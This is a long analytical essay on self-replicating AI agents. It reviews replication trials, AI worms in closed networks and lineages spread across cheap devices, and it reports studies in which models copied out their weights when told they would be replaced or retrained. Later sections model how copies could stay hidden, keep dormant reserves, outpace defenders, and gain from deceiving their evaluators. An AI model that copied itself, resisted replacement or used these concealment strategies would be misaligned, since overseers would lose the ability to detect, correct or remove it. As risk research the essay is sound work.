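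RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, split self-copying into separate skills, such as obtaining computing power and installing a model on it. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An agent that succeeds in only 7% of independent tries would meet this generous standard. The tests also never ran the skills in sequence, where an agent that passed each of four steps half the time would complete all four only once in 16 attempts.

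In May 2026, the AI safety group Palisade Research published a test of the whole sequence, in which an agent had to break into a second machine and leave a working model there. The second machine had one simple weakness and no defences, and the agent knew its address. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives these results:

| Model doing the copying | Took control of the machine | Left a working copy |
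|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 58% | 33% |

Anthropic released the three versions of Opus within nine months. The first version already broke in every time, so the later ones succeeded more often because they were better at moving the model's files and getting them to run. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes in 47 runs with GPT-5 to 12 in 36 with GPT-5.4.

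These rates leave out runs where the model refused the task. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and its success rate over all 124 was 7%. A copy that refuses to reproduce leaves no descendants, so 7% is a better estimate of its birth rate, unless someone rewords the instructions until the model complies.

The 81% is how often Opus 4.6 founded a Qwen lineage, not the birth rate of a Claude lineage. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own systems, so the Claude and GPT agents installed the larger Qwen model instead of copies of themselves. The next generation would have reproduced at Qwen's rate. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that some companies have also added safeguards to stop models from copying out their own weights.

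Palisade also tested whether Qwen's copies could make further copies. The success rate fell from 19% in the first generation to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Each generation faced a machine with a different weakness, so the decline doesn't show that the copies got worse. In a separate run, the smaller Qwen model copied itself across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, starting from a single prompt.

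### From a success rate to a growth rate

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. The table projects the population after one day if every copy makes one attempt an hour and nobody removes any copies. The first projection has unlimited targets. The second has only 1,000 suitable machines, and attempts on occupied machines fail.

| Success rate | Unlimited targets | 1,000 suitable machines |
|---|---|---|
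| 6% | 4 | 4 |
| 33% | 940 | 530 |
| 81% | 1.5 million | 1,000 |

The faster a lineage copies, the sooner the unlimited projection becomes inaccurate. At a success rate of 81%, the projection passes 1,000 copies in under 12 hours. After that, growth depends only on the supply of machines, as it did for Slammer.

The supply of suitable servers might be small, because the larger Qwen model needs about 119 gigabytes of storage and ran on two powerful data-centre processors. Palisade's researchers say that few internet-facing servers have suitable processors, and that finding reachable, vulnerable servers that do is probably the main obstacle to copying outside the laboratory. A low success rate could matter even more if agents depended on one another's help, because a small population might then fall below Crawley and Tanaka's critical size.

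Removing copies quickly could also stop the growth. At one attempt an hour, a copy that succeeds 33% of the time must last about three hours to replace itself, while one that succeeds 6% of the time must last about 17. Critics of the trial expect monitoring on real networks to detect such copying. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and thinks even moderate monitoring would make the results much less alarming. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious.

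Palisade's researchers reply that large transfers are routine where people run AI models, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that lasted 10 days would leave about 14 offspring even at a success rate of 6%. If defenders found it within 10 hours, it would leave an average of 0.6, and the lineage would die out. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long a copy survives, which the trial did not measure.

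### A week in a closed network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses, released an AI worm into it and left it alone for seven days. Over 15 runs, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines. The longest line of descent in each run averaged 5.1 generations and reached 7 in at least one run.

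At a steady growth rate, the population would have doubled about every 38 hours. Growth was probably faster at first and slower once the easiest machines had been taken. The trial had a limited supply of targets, whereas the projection assumed an unlimited one, but the researchers set that limit when they built the network.

On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 88% of them. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's trial copied itself to only 30% of the machines it controlled. But many of the worm's copies had less to set up, because only machines with a suitable graphics processor ran the language model. Weaker machines ran just the surrounding program and sent requests to a stronger machine. A defender could therefore disable many copies on weaker machines by removing the few strong ones.

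Dividing the 20.4 new copies by the 21.4 copies in the population, including the founder, does not give a reliable estimate of lifetime copies, R0. The result, 0.95, suggests decline, but any family tree with one founder gives a figure just below one if all its members count as parents. The last copies had no time to reproduce before the week ended. A better estimate would count the offspring that early copies produced while most machines were still free.

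Guan and colleagues left out features that would have helped the worm hide. Their trial provides a useful baseline for how far a conspicuous worm can spread when nobody responds, but it doesn't show how long the worm's copies would last against defenders.

### Copies on cheap devices

The other trials mostly relied on powerful processors. Zhou and Freeman asked whether an AI lineage could manage without them. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a single 26-billion-parameter model across all of them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day.

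A model small enough to run alone on one cheap device may be much less capable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a model of 1 billion parameters on a small home computer and gave it three devices to control. The model reported switching on a garage light that didn't exist. This was one informal test, but a lineage that saved resources by using a smaller model might make similar mistakes when setting up its copies.

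Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the smaller model in the study took 28 to 51 hours to get running, and the larger one took 71 to 150 hours. If every copy of the larger model made one more copy in that time and never failed, the population would double every three to six days. Starting from one copy, it would take 7 to 15 weeks to reach the size of Kimwolf, a botnet of about two million devices.

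With one copy per group of 15 devices, two million devices would hold about 133,000 copies. Centrum.cz gives the devices' total computing power as at most about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre processor. An equal share for each copy would be at most about 26 seconds of one H100 per day. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) gives the copies' total output as 80,000 tokens a second. At the measured 0.39 tokens a second each, 133,000 copies would produce about 52,000, so the higher figure may assume faster devices.

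Splitting a model across 15 boxes also makes each copy fragile. Mirai infections lasted 10 to 16 days on average when nobody told the owners. If boxes dropped out independently at the same rate, a copy would lose its first box after about 16 to 26 hours. In the 71 to 150 hours it needed to make one offspring, it would lose three to nine boxes. The copy would have to keep replacing boxes to survive, and each replacement would leave one fewer box for its offspring. A copy might lose boxes more slowly than Mirai did, however, because restarting a device removed Mirai but might not delete a stored model.

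### Whether the GLM-5.2 runs were self-copying

Zhou and Freeman also tested the whole copying cycle on eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. The devices accepted commands without checking who sent them. The researchers had also placed the necessary program on the first device in advance, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic实验显示AI模型具备受控自复制能力，小模型2026年底能力预测引关注* (2026).

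However, the model that GLM-5.2 installed on each device was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, says that GLM-5.2 was far too large for a TV box and ran on a separate server. The number of Llama copies grew from one run of the cycle to the next, but GLM-5.2 made no copies of itself. If the Llama copies depended on GLM-5.2's reasoning to spread, switching off one server would have stopped them all from spreading. The runs therefore show that an AI model can manage every step of the work, but they don't show that a lineage can pass on the ability to do it.

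Michael Bailey, who helped write the study of Mirai, told Bonifacic that the network was emulated and that getting into each device was trivial. He also called self-replication "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because the researchers split a model across devices, which worms and viruses don't do. The first objection is more damaging, because it makes the success rate weak evidence about real devices. The second affects how to count copies. Fifteen devices that run one agent together can still be one copy, but two million devices would then be only about 133,000 copies.

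Bailey nevertheless expects self-replicating models to arrive. He thinks they will mainly change who builds botnets, since a model could adapt the software to new hardware, as people had to do for Mirai. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Bailey doubted that they had demonstrated the idea convincingly.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. According to Huxiu, the forecast uses a general index of model ability, on which open models of up to 30 billion parameters had gained about 13.7 points a year. The index doesn't directly measure success at attacking or copying. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, told Bonifacic he would have guessed the summer of 2027 instead. Even a small model that matched GLM-5.2 in ability would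 still be limited by the speed of the device it ran on.

### Notes passed to the next copy

The same study also tested inheritance. The 9-billion-parameter model successfully set up a model in 45% of attempts when it started without notes. When each generation read notes from earlier ones, the rate rose to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* says it reached 84% by the fifth generation.

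An improvement of this size could determine whether a lineage survives. Suppose each attempt takes 40 hours, a copy lasts 72 hours on average, and only the setup step can fail.

| Notes | Setup success | Lifetime copies (R0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.8 |
| Inherited, lowest result | 61% | 1.1 |
| Inherited, highest result | 84% | 1.5 |

Without notes the lineage dies out, and with them it grows, although the model and its hardware are the same.

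Digital Trends compares the result to the ideas of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates this kind of change from selection:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a trait, such as a copy's success rate when using its notes, w is the number of offspring a copy leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is selection, which is positive if copies with better notes leave more offspring. The second is the average difference in z between parents and offspring, weighted by the number of offspring each parent leaves.

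The gain from 45% to 84% seems to come from inherited learning rather than selection, which would place it in the second term. The model's weights stayed the same while later copies read the notes of earlier ones, and press accounts of the study mention no competition between different sets of notes.

Selection could act on notes if some lineages had better ones than others. Suppose two lineages start at equal size, one with notes that give a 61% success rate and the other with notes that give 84%, and every copy makes one attempt per period. After five periods, selection would raise the average success rate from 72.5% to about 76%. It could never raise the average above 84%, because selection only spreads existing notes. Learning was much faster in the trial and did not require any copies to die. A lineage that learned this way could also adapt while it still had plenty of room, before crowding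 made selection strong.

### Whether agents copy themselves without being told to

A lineage won't grow if its members can copy themselves but never try. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarises several tests of whether AI models try. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning they would be replaced.

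In another 2024 experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts to self-copy in its evaluations, even though models' success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These results are poor guides to how often an ordinary agent would start copying itself, because researchers chose the situations that prompted the attempts.

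A lineage may continue even if its model is not inclined to copy itself. In Palisade's run across three continents, each copy passed the original prompt to the next, so the instruction to reproduce was inherited along with the model. If a copy dropped the instruction, its branch would probably end there, so selection could preserve the instruction in a population that began with a single human request.

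### Competition under removal

TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic expects AI worms to face a tradeoff between stealth and copying speed. Sending multi-gigabyte files to each new device, or running one model across many devices, creates unusual traffic. The visible copier faces the same tradeoff, but none of these trials measured how much each extra copy raises the risk of removal.

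None of these trials let fast and frugal lineages compete over generations while someone removed copies. Palisade followed single lines of descent, Guan and colleagues released one worm into each network, and the inherited notes belonged to a model working alone. To test the theory, researchers could put two lineages with the same model in a closed network, give them one limited pool of computing power, and have one lineage devote more of its share to copying. They would remove copies at random in some runs and in response to activity in others. The trial would have to be long, since the frugal lineage in the earlier two-lineage example took 44 months to catch up with the fast one.

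## Whether agents that plan would follow the same rules

In a trial like that, the fast lineage's agents might notice the pool of computing power running low and slow down before selection had removed any of them. Unlike natural selection, an agent can look ahead and choose its copying rate for a reason. Writers on the long-term future have argued since the 1990s about whether such choices would matter, mostly using the example of civilisations that spread through space.

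### Colonists at the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) applies economics to colonists who spread from star to star. The colonists plan how long to stay at each star, how many ships to send, and how fast and sturdy to make them. Hanson assumes that their values vary or can change, that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star before reaching it, and that the process has gone on for a very long time.

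Under these assumptions, the colonists at the frontier must be those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. If colonies there could multiply while keeping up with the frontier, some could give up part of that growth for speed and pull ahead. This stops only when each colony founds just one successor on average. The frontier colonists therefore maximise

distance between colonies ÷ time per generation

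as long as lifetime copies, R0, stay at one or more.

Suppose one type of colony founds three others, each 10 light years further out, every 100 years. A second type founds an average of 1.2, at the same distance, every 80 years. The first type has the higher growth rate, r, and the higher R0. But after 10,000 years it has travelled 1,000 light years and the second type 1,250, so the second type reaches every new star first. This happens whatever either type values, and colonists who stop to enjoy a star fall behind.

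Even so, Hanson's winners don't reproduce as fast as they can, or with as few resources as they can. At the frontier, a trillion plain ships are only as valuable as a million that penetrate twice as well, so colonists do better by equipping each ship heavily. In two cases, Hanson could also show that colonists shaped by selection would not launch ships until growth at home had slowed, presumably because resources kept at home would multiply faster until then.

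In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a related worry that minds that spent some of their resources on things they enjoyed would lose out to minds that spent everything on competing. He thought the only reliable way to prevent this was coordination by a single top-level authority that could set the terms of competition.

Hanson's argument depends on a frontier that lasts for many generations. *Space races* points out that settlers who travel very long distances in each step go through few generations, so selection has less time to act. The frontier for self-copying agents might also last only a few generations. Slammer ran out of vulnerable machines after only about 16 doublings.

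### Different goals, same strategy

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that selection need not favour any particular goal. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people and an agent that wants to fill it with copies of itself both have to survive, gather resources and stop rivals from taking over. If both understand this, they will behave alike until it is time to use what they have gathered. Hendrycks's prediction that selection favours selfish systems would then be wrong, although unselfish systems would compete just as hard as selfish ones while they were growing.

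The Price equation implies that selection changes a trait only if the trait is correlated with the number of offspring. If every lineage copies itself at the same optimal rate, whatever its goal, that correlation is zero, and selection leaves the mix of goals unchanged. According to Christiano, animals differ because they don't work backwards from distant goals to present actions. Selection therefore gave them drives that lead directly to reproduction.

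Carl Shulman applied a similar argument to Hanson's colonists. He compared a civilisation that cares only about spreading with one that wants to fill the stars with happy lives. The second can spread at almost full speed until it reaches the most distant galaxies it can, then turn to its real goal. Its probes need only a few extra instructions. If these slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. Hanson replied that patient colonists could do this, but that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

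*Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, divides his argument into three premises, the first being that those who care most about the future will have the most influence on it. The reply expresses more doubt about what follows from this, because a vast number of unknown factors will interact to shape the future.

### Skill, patience and faithful copying

Selection would still favour some goals if lineages that held them were better at finding the best strategy, but small differences in skill would have little effect. In the visible-copier example, r peaks at 0.48 when a copy makes one new copy a month. A lineage that made 0.8 or 1.2 a month would grow at 0.46, and after a year it would have 79% as many copies as a lineage that made one a month. A lineage that made 0.5 a month would have 22% as many.

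Agents could also imitate one another. In 2019 Christiano discussed the "strategy-stealing assumption" that, for any strategy an AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a comparable one. Agents that saw a rival lineage growing faster could likewise adopt its copying rate within a day, but they would find it harder to adopt a better model or the notes the rival had inherited.

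Differences in patience have larger effects. Suppose each copy has a surplus of 4 credits a month, a new copy costs 8, and takedowns remove 20% of copies a month. A lineage that spends its whole surplus on copying grows by 30% a month. A lineage that spends a tenth of its surplus on its goal grows by 25%, and after two years it has only 39% as many copies as the first. Christiano accepts this point and concludes that selection favours patience. But many agents would have goals that don't reward waiting, such as finishing a task by Friday.

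A patient lineage also needs a time when it can safely stop competing. Shulman's colonists can turn to their goal once there is nowhere left to expand, provided that distance protects what they hold. Agents on rented servers would have to keep replacing lost copies even once there was no room to expand. Suppose the market in the example fills up until only 40% of copying attempts succeed, so a lineage that spends its whole surplus on copying just replaces its losses. A rival that spent a tenth of its surplus on its goal would shrink by 2% a month and lose half its copies in under three years.

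The argument also requires goals to pass intact from parent to copy. Shulman expects them to, because computers can detect and correct copying errors. But the same instructions may produce different behaviour in a different model. Christiano observes that a foundation's values drift towards those of the people it can hire. A text-file lineage might similarly drift towards whatever its provider's current model tends to do.

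Suppose one copy in a thousand has lost the lineage's goal and spends everything on copying. The time its descendants need to catch up with the rest is about ln(1,000) divided by the difference in r, so it depends on how much the others spend on the goal:

| Share of surplus spent on the goal | Monthly growth with the goal | Monthly growth without it | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.5% | 30% | About 150 years |
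| 10% | 25% | 30% | About 15 years |
| 50% | 5% | 30% | Under 3 years |

Shulman's argument therefore works best for goals that require almost no spending until the end. A lineage that acted on its goal every month would be much more vulnerable to copies that abandoned the goal.

### Agents that design their descendants

Planning could also change what copies inherit, since an AI could design a successor that had little in common with itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts the mathematics of selection to this case. Its model population starts from one program. Each program can design various successors, which design others, so the possible lines of descent form an endless branching tree in which no line returns to an earlier design.

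In each generation,

number of copies of design n = sum over all parents m of (copies of m) × f(m) × Q(n, m)

Here f(m) is the fitness of a parent m, which represents the computing power people give to its descendants, and Q(n, m) is the chance that m designs n. In the model, people control f but not Q, because what a program designs depends on how it runs.

A program's own fitness may be a poor predictor of its lineage's future. Harris instead uses the lineage exponent, the long-run growth factor per generation of all a program's descendants. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but its descendants all have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants all have a fitness of 2. Each has 4 descendants after three generations. After ten generations, A still has 4 and B has 512. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 2. Whenever the exponents of two competing lineages settle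 at different values, the lineage with the higher exponent takes over.

Fitness does not always rise in this model. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, fitness can fall towards zero, because selection has no better branch to favour. Harris proves that average fitness rises to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy is as fit as its parent and only makes copies of itself.

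Programs that keep redesigning themselves then lose at least a share η of their offspring to the locked group in every generation, while locked copies lose none. The fittest locked copies eventually outgrow everything else, and almost the whole population stops redesigning itself. If fitness has no upper limit, this may not happen, because a new design could outgrow all earlier locked copies even though many of its own successors don't work.

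A weaker condition gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose each program has at least a chance η of designing a successor as fit as itself, but that successor may design worse ones. If η is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the geometric mean of the population's fitness over many generations is guaranteed only to be at least 0.2. Agents that kept some unmodified copies running would meet this weaker condition, but would meet the stronger one only if those copies never redesigned themselves.

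Harris then considers AIs that can deceive their human evaluators. He assumes that fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and deception, and that AIs pass on the two independently. With locking and an upper limit, selection maximises both. For example, if capability can contribute up to 5 and deception up to 3, only programs with the most of both reach the highest total of 8. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on an objective task instead of by human judgement. Programs might still cheat on the task, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators in particular.

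This result assumes that deception does not reduce capability. If a program had to divide a fixed budget between the two, it could not maximise both, and selection might favour mostly one or a mixture, depending on how much fitness each credit added.

Harris's programs also plan less than the agents in the other arguments. They design successors, but they don't communicate, merge their code or change their designs in response to rivals. People decide how much computing power each program receives, which they would not do in a rogue population. But customers and hosting companies would have some of the same influence there, so an agent that earned more by misleading its customers could still have an advantage.

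### People who have fewer children than they could

People already plan their reproduction, and in rich societies they have fewer children than they could raise. The offspring-size tradeoff is one possible explanation. If parents with few children can give each child more education and money, they might have more descendants in later generations.

In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this with records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. People who had fewer children had descendants who did better in education, income and similar outcomes, and the benefit was greatest in families that were already well off. But they also had fewer descendants in later generations.

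The study can't rule out a benefit that appears only in a catastrophe. If wealth helped a family survive a famine that came once in several centuries, four generations of records from a peaceful country would probably not show it. Still, the study is good evidence that planners don't automatically maximise their number of descendants. People also want other things, and contraception lets them have sex without having children. A self-copying agent could similarly spend its surplus on the task in its instructions and make few copies.

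Selection could eventually undo this. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control. According to a 1985 source, the average Hutterite woman had nine children, and the group grew even though many members left. Bostrom thinks that if present social and economic conditions never changed, this kind of growth would eventually prove right the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations grow until food runs short.

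How far such a group spreads depends on how many of its children stay. Suppose women in 1% of a population have six children on average and women in the other 99% have 1.6. If a fifth of the group's children leave and adopt the majority's way of life, the group makes up more than half of the population after five generations, or about 150 years. If half leave, its share levels off at about a third, because former members keep adding to the majority.

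People also change as conditions change. Hutterite women now have far fewer than nine children. In 2014 Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled how family size passes from parents to children through culture. In their model, this inheritance raises fertility over time, but fertility may stay low if new ways of life keep appearing quickly. Many rich countries have had fertility below the replacement level only since about the 1970s, so there has been little time to see which happens.

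Restraint might end much sooner among agents. At two months per generation, the five generations in the example would take ten months. Copies that inherited their instructions exactly would not leave the group as Hutterite children do, but a planner could change its mind faster than a culture can. The human record is therefore a better guide to what planners may choose than to how long their choices would last.

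### What a planner could do that selection cannot

An agent that plans can delay copying until conditions improve, even if they have never improved that way before. Suppose a copy costs 8 credits now but will cost 4 in three months, and each agent has a surplus of 4 credits a month. If one agent and its copies keep copying steadily, their number grows by a factor of 1.5 each month and reaches about 3.4 after three months. If the agent saves its surplus instead, it has 12 credits by then and can buy three copies at the lower price, making four agents in total. Selection could favour this kind of waiting if prices dropped at regular intervals, as it has favoured animals that wait for spring, but a lineage could not evolve in advance to wait for a drop that happens only once.

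Waiting is risky if copies are often lost. If takedowns remove 20% of copies a month, the steady copier averages about 2.2 copies after three months. The agent that waits has a 51% chance of lasting that long, so it averages about 2.05. A planner would need to know its risk of removal as well as the future price.

Unlike microbes that switch in response to a signal, a planner could also change strategy before the first sweep it faced, for instance after reading that a provider was about to retire its model. Even without a warning, it could estimate the chance of a sweep and calculate how many copies to keep dormant. A wrong estimate would slow its long-run growth. In the earlier sweep example, if an agent estimated the chance of a sweep at 5% when it was really 20%, it would keep only 7.5% of its copies dormant instead of 30%, and its long-run growth factor would be 1.38 instead of 1.58.

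An agent might also decide not to copy itself because a copy could become a rival, either by rewriting its own goals or by competing for the same income. Suppose the work available to an agent brings in 20 credits a month however many copies share it, and each copy spends 6 on running. A single copy has 14 credits a month left for its goal, while two have 8 between them and three have 2. An agent that cared only about its goal might keep one copy running, perhaps with a second as insurance. Selection for copies would instead lead to three, the most that the income can support.

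The single copy can keep its 14 credits only if it can keep others out. If a rival lineage could move in and take a share of the work, holding back would leave room for it, so a planner might have to make copies it would rather not have.

### Selection among planners

Selection therefore still acts on agents that plan, but planning changes which differences it can act on. Lineages that choose the same copying rate may still differ in how well they estimate risks. For example, if ten lineages planned carefully but five thought a sweep was impossible and kept no dormant copies, the first sweep would remove those five. The survivors would look like better planners, though some might have been dormant by luck.

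Selection could also act on what planners want. It would favour goals that can wait over goals that require spending resources now, and agents that valued copying for its own sake would have no reason to stop when the market filled up. In people, the desire for children varies and runs in families to some extent. Better family planning may strengthen selection on that desire, because people who want more children are then more likely to be the ones who have them.

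Coordination could limit this selection. Hanson (2008) argues that the descendants who prevail on a space frontier may exploit their surroundings or disturb them little, depending on how strongly they coordinate. Planners have some ways of coordinating that animals lack. In the earlier pool shared by ten copies, each copy gained by taking an extra credit whatever the others did, but all ten lost if everyone took one. Copies with the same model, instructions and information will often reach the same decision. A copy that understood this would expect the other nine to take an extra credit if it did, leaving it 1 credit worse off, so it might not take one.

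Like restraint among kin, this would fail if one copy changed its instructions or an unrelated lineage joined the pool. The others might detect the change by reading that copy's files, if it let them see the ones it really used. They would then have to exclude or remove it, and either would use credits they could otherwise spend on copying.

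## Whether slow, hidden populations are more dangerous

Agents might come to copy slowly and stay out of sight because selection favours it or because they choose to. It isn't obvious whether that should worry people more or less than a fast, visible population would, partly because "dangerous" can mean at least four things:

- Harm per copy is the damage one copy does in a given time.
- Total size is the number of copies running when people respond.
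- Difficulty of removal is how much work it takes to get rid of every copy and keep the lineage from returning.
- Loss of warning is how far the population grows before anyone knows about it.

Selection for slow, quiet copying can lower the first and raise the other three. In the earlier example, a quiet copy lasts 20 months on average, while a fast copy lasts two and a half. After two years, the quiet lineage has about 29 copies to the fast lineage's 10. At that point, the quiet lineage would do less total harm only if each of its copies did less than about a third as much harm as a fast copy.

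Harm per copy might not fall at all, because copying is only one of the things an agent does. An agent that made one copy a year could still defraud people every day.

### Thirty days or five hundred

Suppose two lineages each start from one copy. One doubles every 3 days and people notice it at 1,000 copies, while the other doubles every 30 days and people notice it only at 100,000. People would notice the fast lineage after about ten doublings, or 30 days, and the slow one after nearly 17 doublings, or about 500 days.

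The slow lineage has far more opportunity to do harm before discovery. Its copies run for a total of about 4.3 million copy-days, compared with about 4,300 for the fast lineage. The slow lineage would do less total harm only if a slow copy did less than a thousandth as much harm per day as a fast copy.

After discovery, the fast lineage may be the bigger problem. If defenders take 10 days to respond, the fast lineage grows to about 10,000 copies and the slow one to 126,000. If they take 30 days, the fast lineage passes a million while the slow one doubles to 200,000. The fast lineage is larger if the response takes more than about 22 days.

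The example assumes that people overlook the slow lineage until it is 100 times as large, but slow copying alone may not keep it hidden until then. Suppose people notice a lineage once its copies have attracted a certain total amount of attention, which the fast lineage reaches at 1,000 copies. A lineage that copies a tenth as fast takes ten times as long to reach any given size, so its copies have ten times as long to attract attention.

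| What attracts attention | Size at which people notice the slow lineage | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Running at all | About 100 | 200 days |
| Each act of copying | 1,000 | 300 days |
| The square of the copying rate | 10,000 | 400 days |

The last row uses the same rule as the visible-copier example, and even then the slow lineage reaches only 10,000 copies. For the lineage to reach 100,000, each slow copy would have to attract a thousandth as much attention per day as a fast one, so the lineage would need to be well hidden as well as slow. If people could easily recognise a slow lineage, they would have more warning than with a fast one.

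### Who gains from the delay

The slow lineage leaves 470 more days for defences or agents to improve. Suppose the size at which people notice either lineage halves every 100 days because detection improves, or doubles every 100 days because the agents get better at concealment.

| What improves | People notice the fast lineage | People notice the slow lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 30, at 1,000 copies | Day 498, at 100,000 copies |
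| Detection | Day 29, at 820 copies | Day 383, at 7,000 copies |
| Concealment | Day 31, at 1,240 copies | Day 712, at 14 million copies |

People discover the fast lineage too soon for improvements in detection or concealment to matter much. The slow one could be fairly small or enormous when people find it, depending on whether detection or concealment improves faster. If concealment improved enough to double the size at which people would notice the lineage every 30 days, the lineage would never grow past that size. It would also stay hidden if a shortage of machines stopped its growth at 50,000 copies, before anyone noticed.

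In *Darwin's LLMs*, Turtel argues that an early outbreak might be the best case, because people would build detectors and other countermeasures while AI still depended on humans. In his worst case, the outbreak comes after AI no longer needs humans but before humans have built defences. However, he also expects escaped AIs to be stealthy, and an early outbreak would not prompt anyone to build defences if nobody noticed it.

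Delay also helps defenders only if they use it, and many owners left Conficker on their machines for years. Agents may make better use of the time. In Anthropic's trial, inherited notes nearly doubled the rate at which a small model set up new copies. A text-file lineage could improve even without keeping notes, since its provider might replace the model with a more capable one. But the new model might refuse to cooperate, or the provider might monitor its use more closely.

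### Small budgets and hidden reserves

A population may be slow because it has little computing power, as a lineage running on cheap TV boxes would. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that models that can reliably complete the whole copying process are still too large for such devices. Even copies that could run there might be too scattered to reach the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's model. According to TechRadar, Anthropic thinks the tradeoff between stealth and copying speed favours the defender.

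But a hidden population doesn't have to stay slow. Suppose the slow lineage switches to doubling every 3 days just before it reaches 100,000 copies. If defenders notice the change at once and take 10 days to respond, they will face about a million copies. A lineage that had copied fast from the beginning would have only about 10,000 when defenders responded. Hidden growth therefore gives the agents 100 times as many copies, provided there is room for them.

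Money reserves would probably be smaller than 500 days of growth suggests. In a lineage that doubles every 30 days and loses no copies, half the copies are always less than 30 days old, so most have had little time to save. Large reserves are more likely once growth has stopped and copies last a long time.

The copies would also find it difficult to act together after 500 days of separation. Some might have rewritten their instructions, and a signal that reached all of them might reach defenders too. Copies that had stayed alike would be easier to coordinate, but defenders who found one could learn to recognise the others.

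### Infections that spread before symptoms

Epidemiologists have studied how hidden spread affects control. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, modelled outbreaks that health workers fight by isolating people with symptoms. Isolation reduces the number of people each case infects from R0 to

R0 × (1 − ε + εθ)

where ε is how effective isolation is and θ is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or without any. Even perfect isolation works only if θ is less than 1/R0, meaning that each person infects fewer than one other before showing symptoms. If R0 is 5 and θ is 10%, perfect isolation reduces the number to 0.5 and the outbreak ends. If θ is 30%, the number is 1.5 and the outbreak continues.

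Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four infections from published studies:

| Infection | R0 | Share spread without symptoms (θ) |
|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong | Under 11% |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | Under 20% |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30–50% |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Over 80% |

They concluded that effective isolation was enough to stop SARS and that smallpox would also need contact tracing. Influenza would be very hard to control even with both measures, and they would have done little against the early spread of HIV. In the best-fitting model of COVID-19 in *High infectiousness immediately before COVID-19 symptom onset*, 65% of transmission from people who developed symptoms happened before their symptoms began. At that share, isolation alone would stop the spread only if R0 were below about 1.5.

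For agents, θ would be the share of new copies that a parent makes before defenders can recognise the parent. If each copy made four others over its lifetime, and made more than one of them before it could be recognised, removing every recognisable copy would not stop the growth. This result depends on how much of the spread is hidden, not on how slow it is. Influenza spreads quickly and HIV slowly, and both are hard to control. Slowness can even help defenders. Fraser and colleagues thought contact tracing would probably be unfeasible for influenza, partly because symptoms appear in only two days.

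The model describes a best case in which people mix evenly and isolation is immediate. Delays in isolation have the same effect as a higher θ. The comparison with agents is also loose, because people don't control when their symptoms appear, whereas an agent might control when it does something noticeable. But a provider that knew which files to look for could search its machines without waiting for suspicious behaviour.

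### Dormant survivors that became resistant

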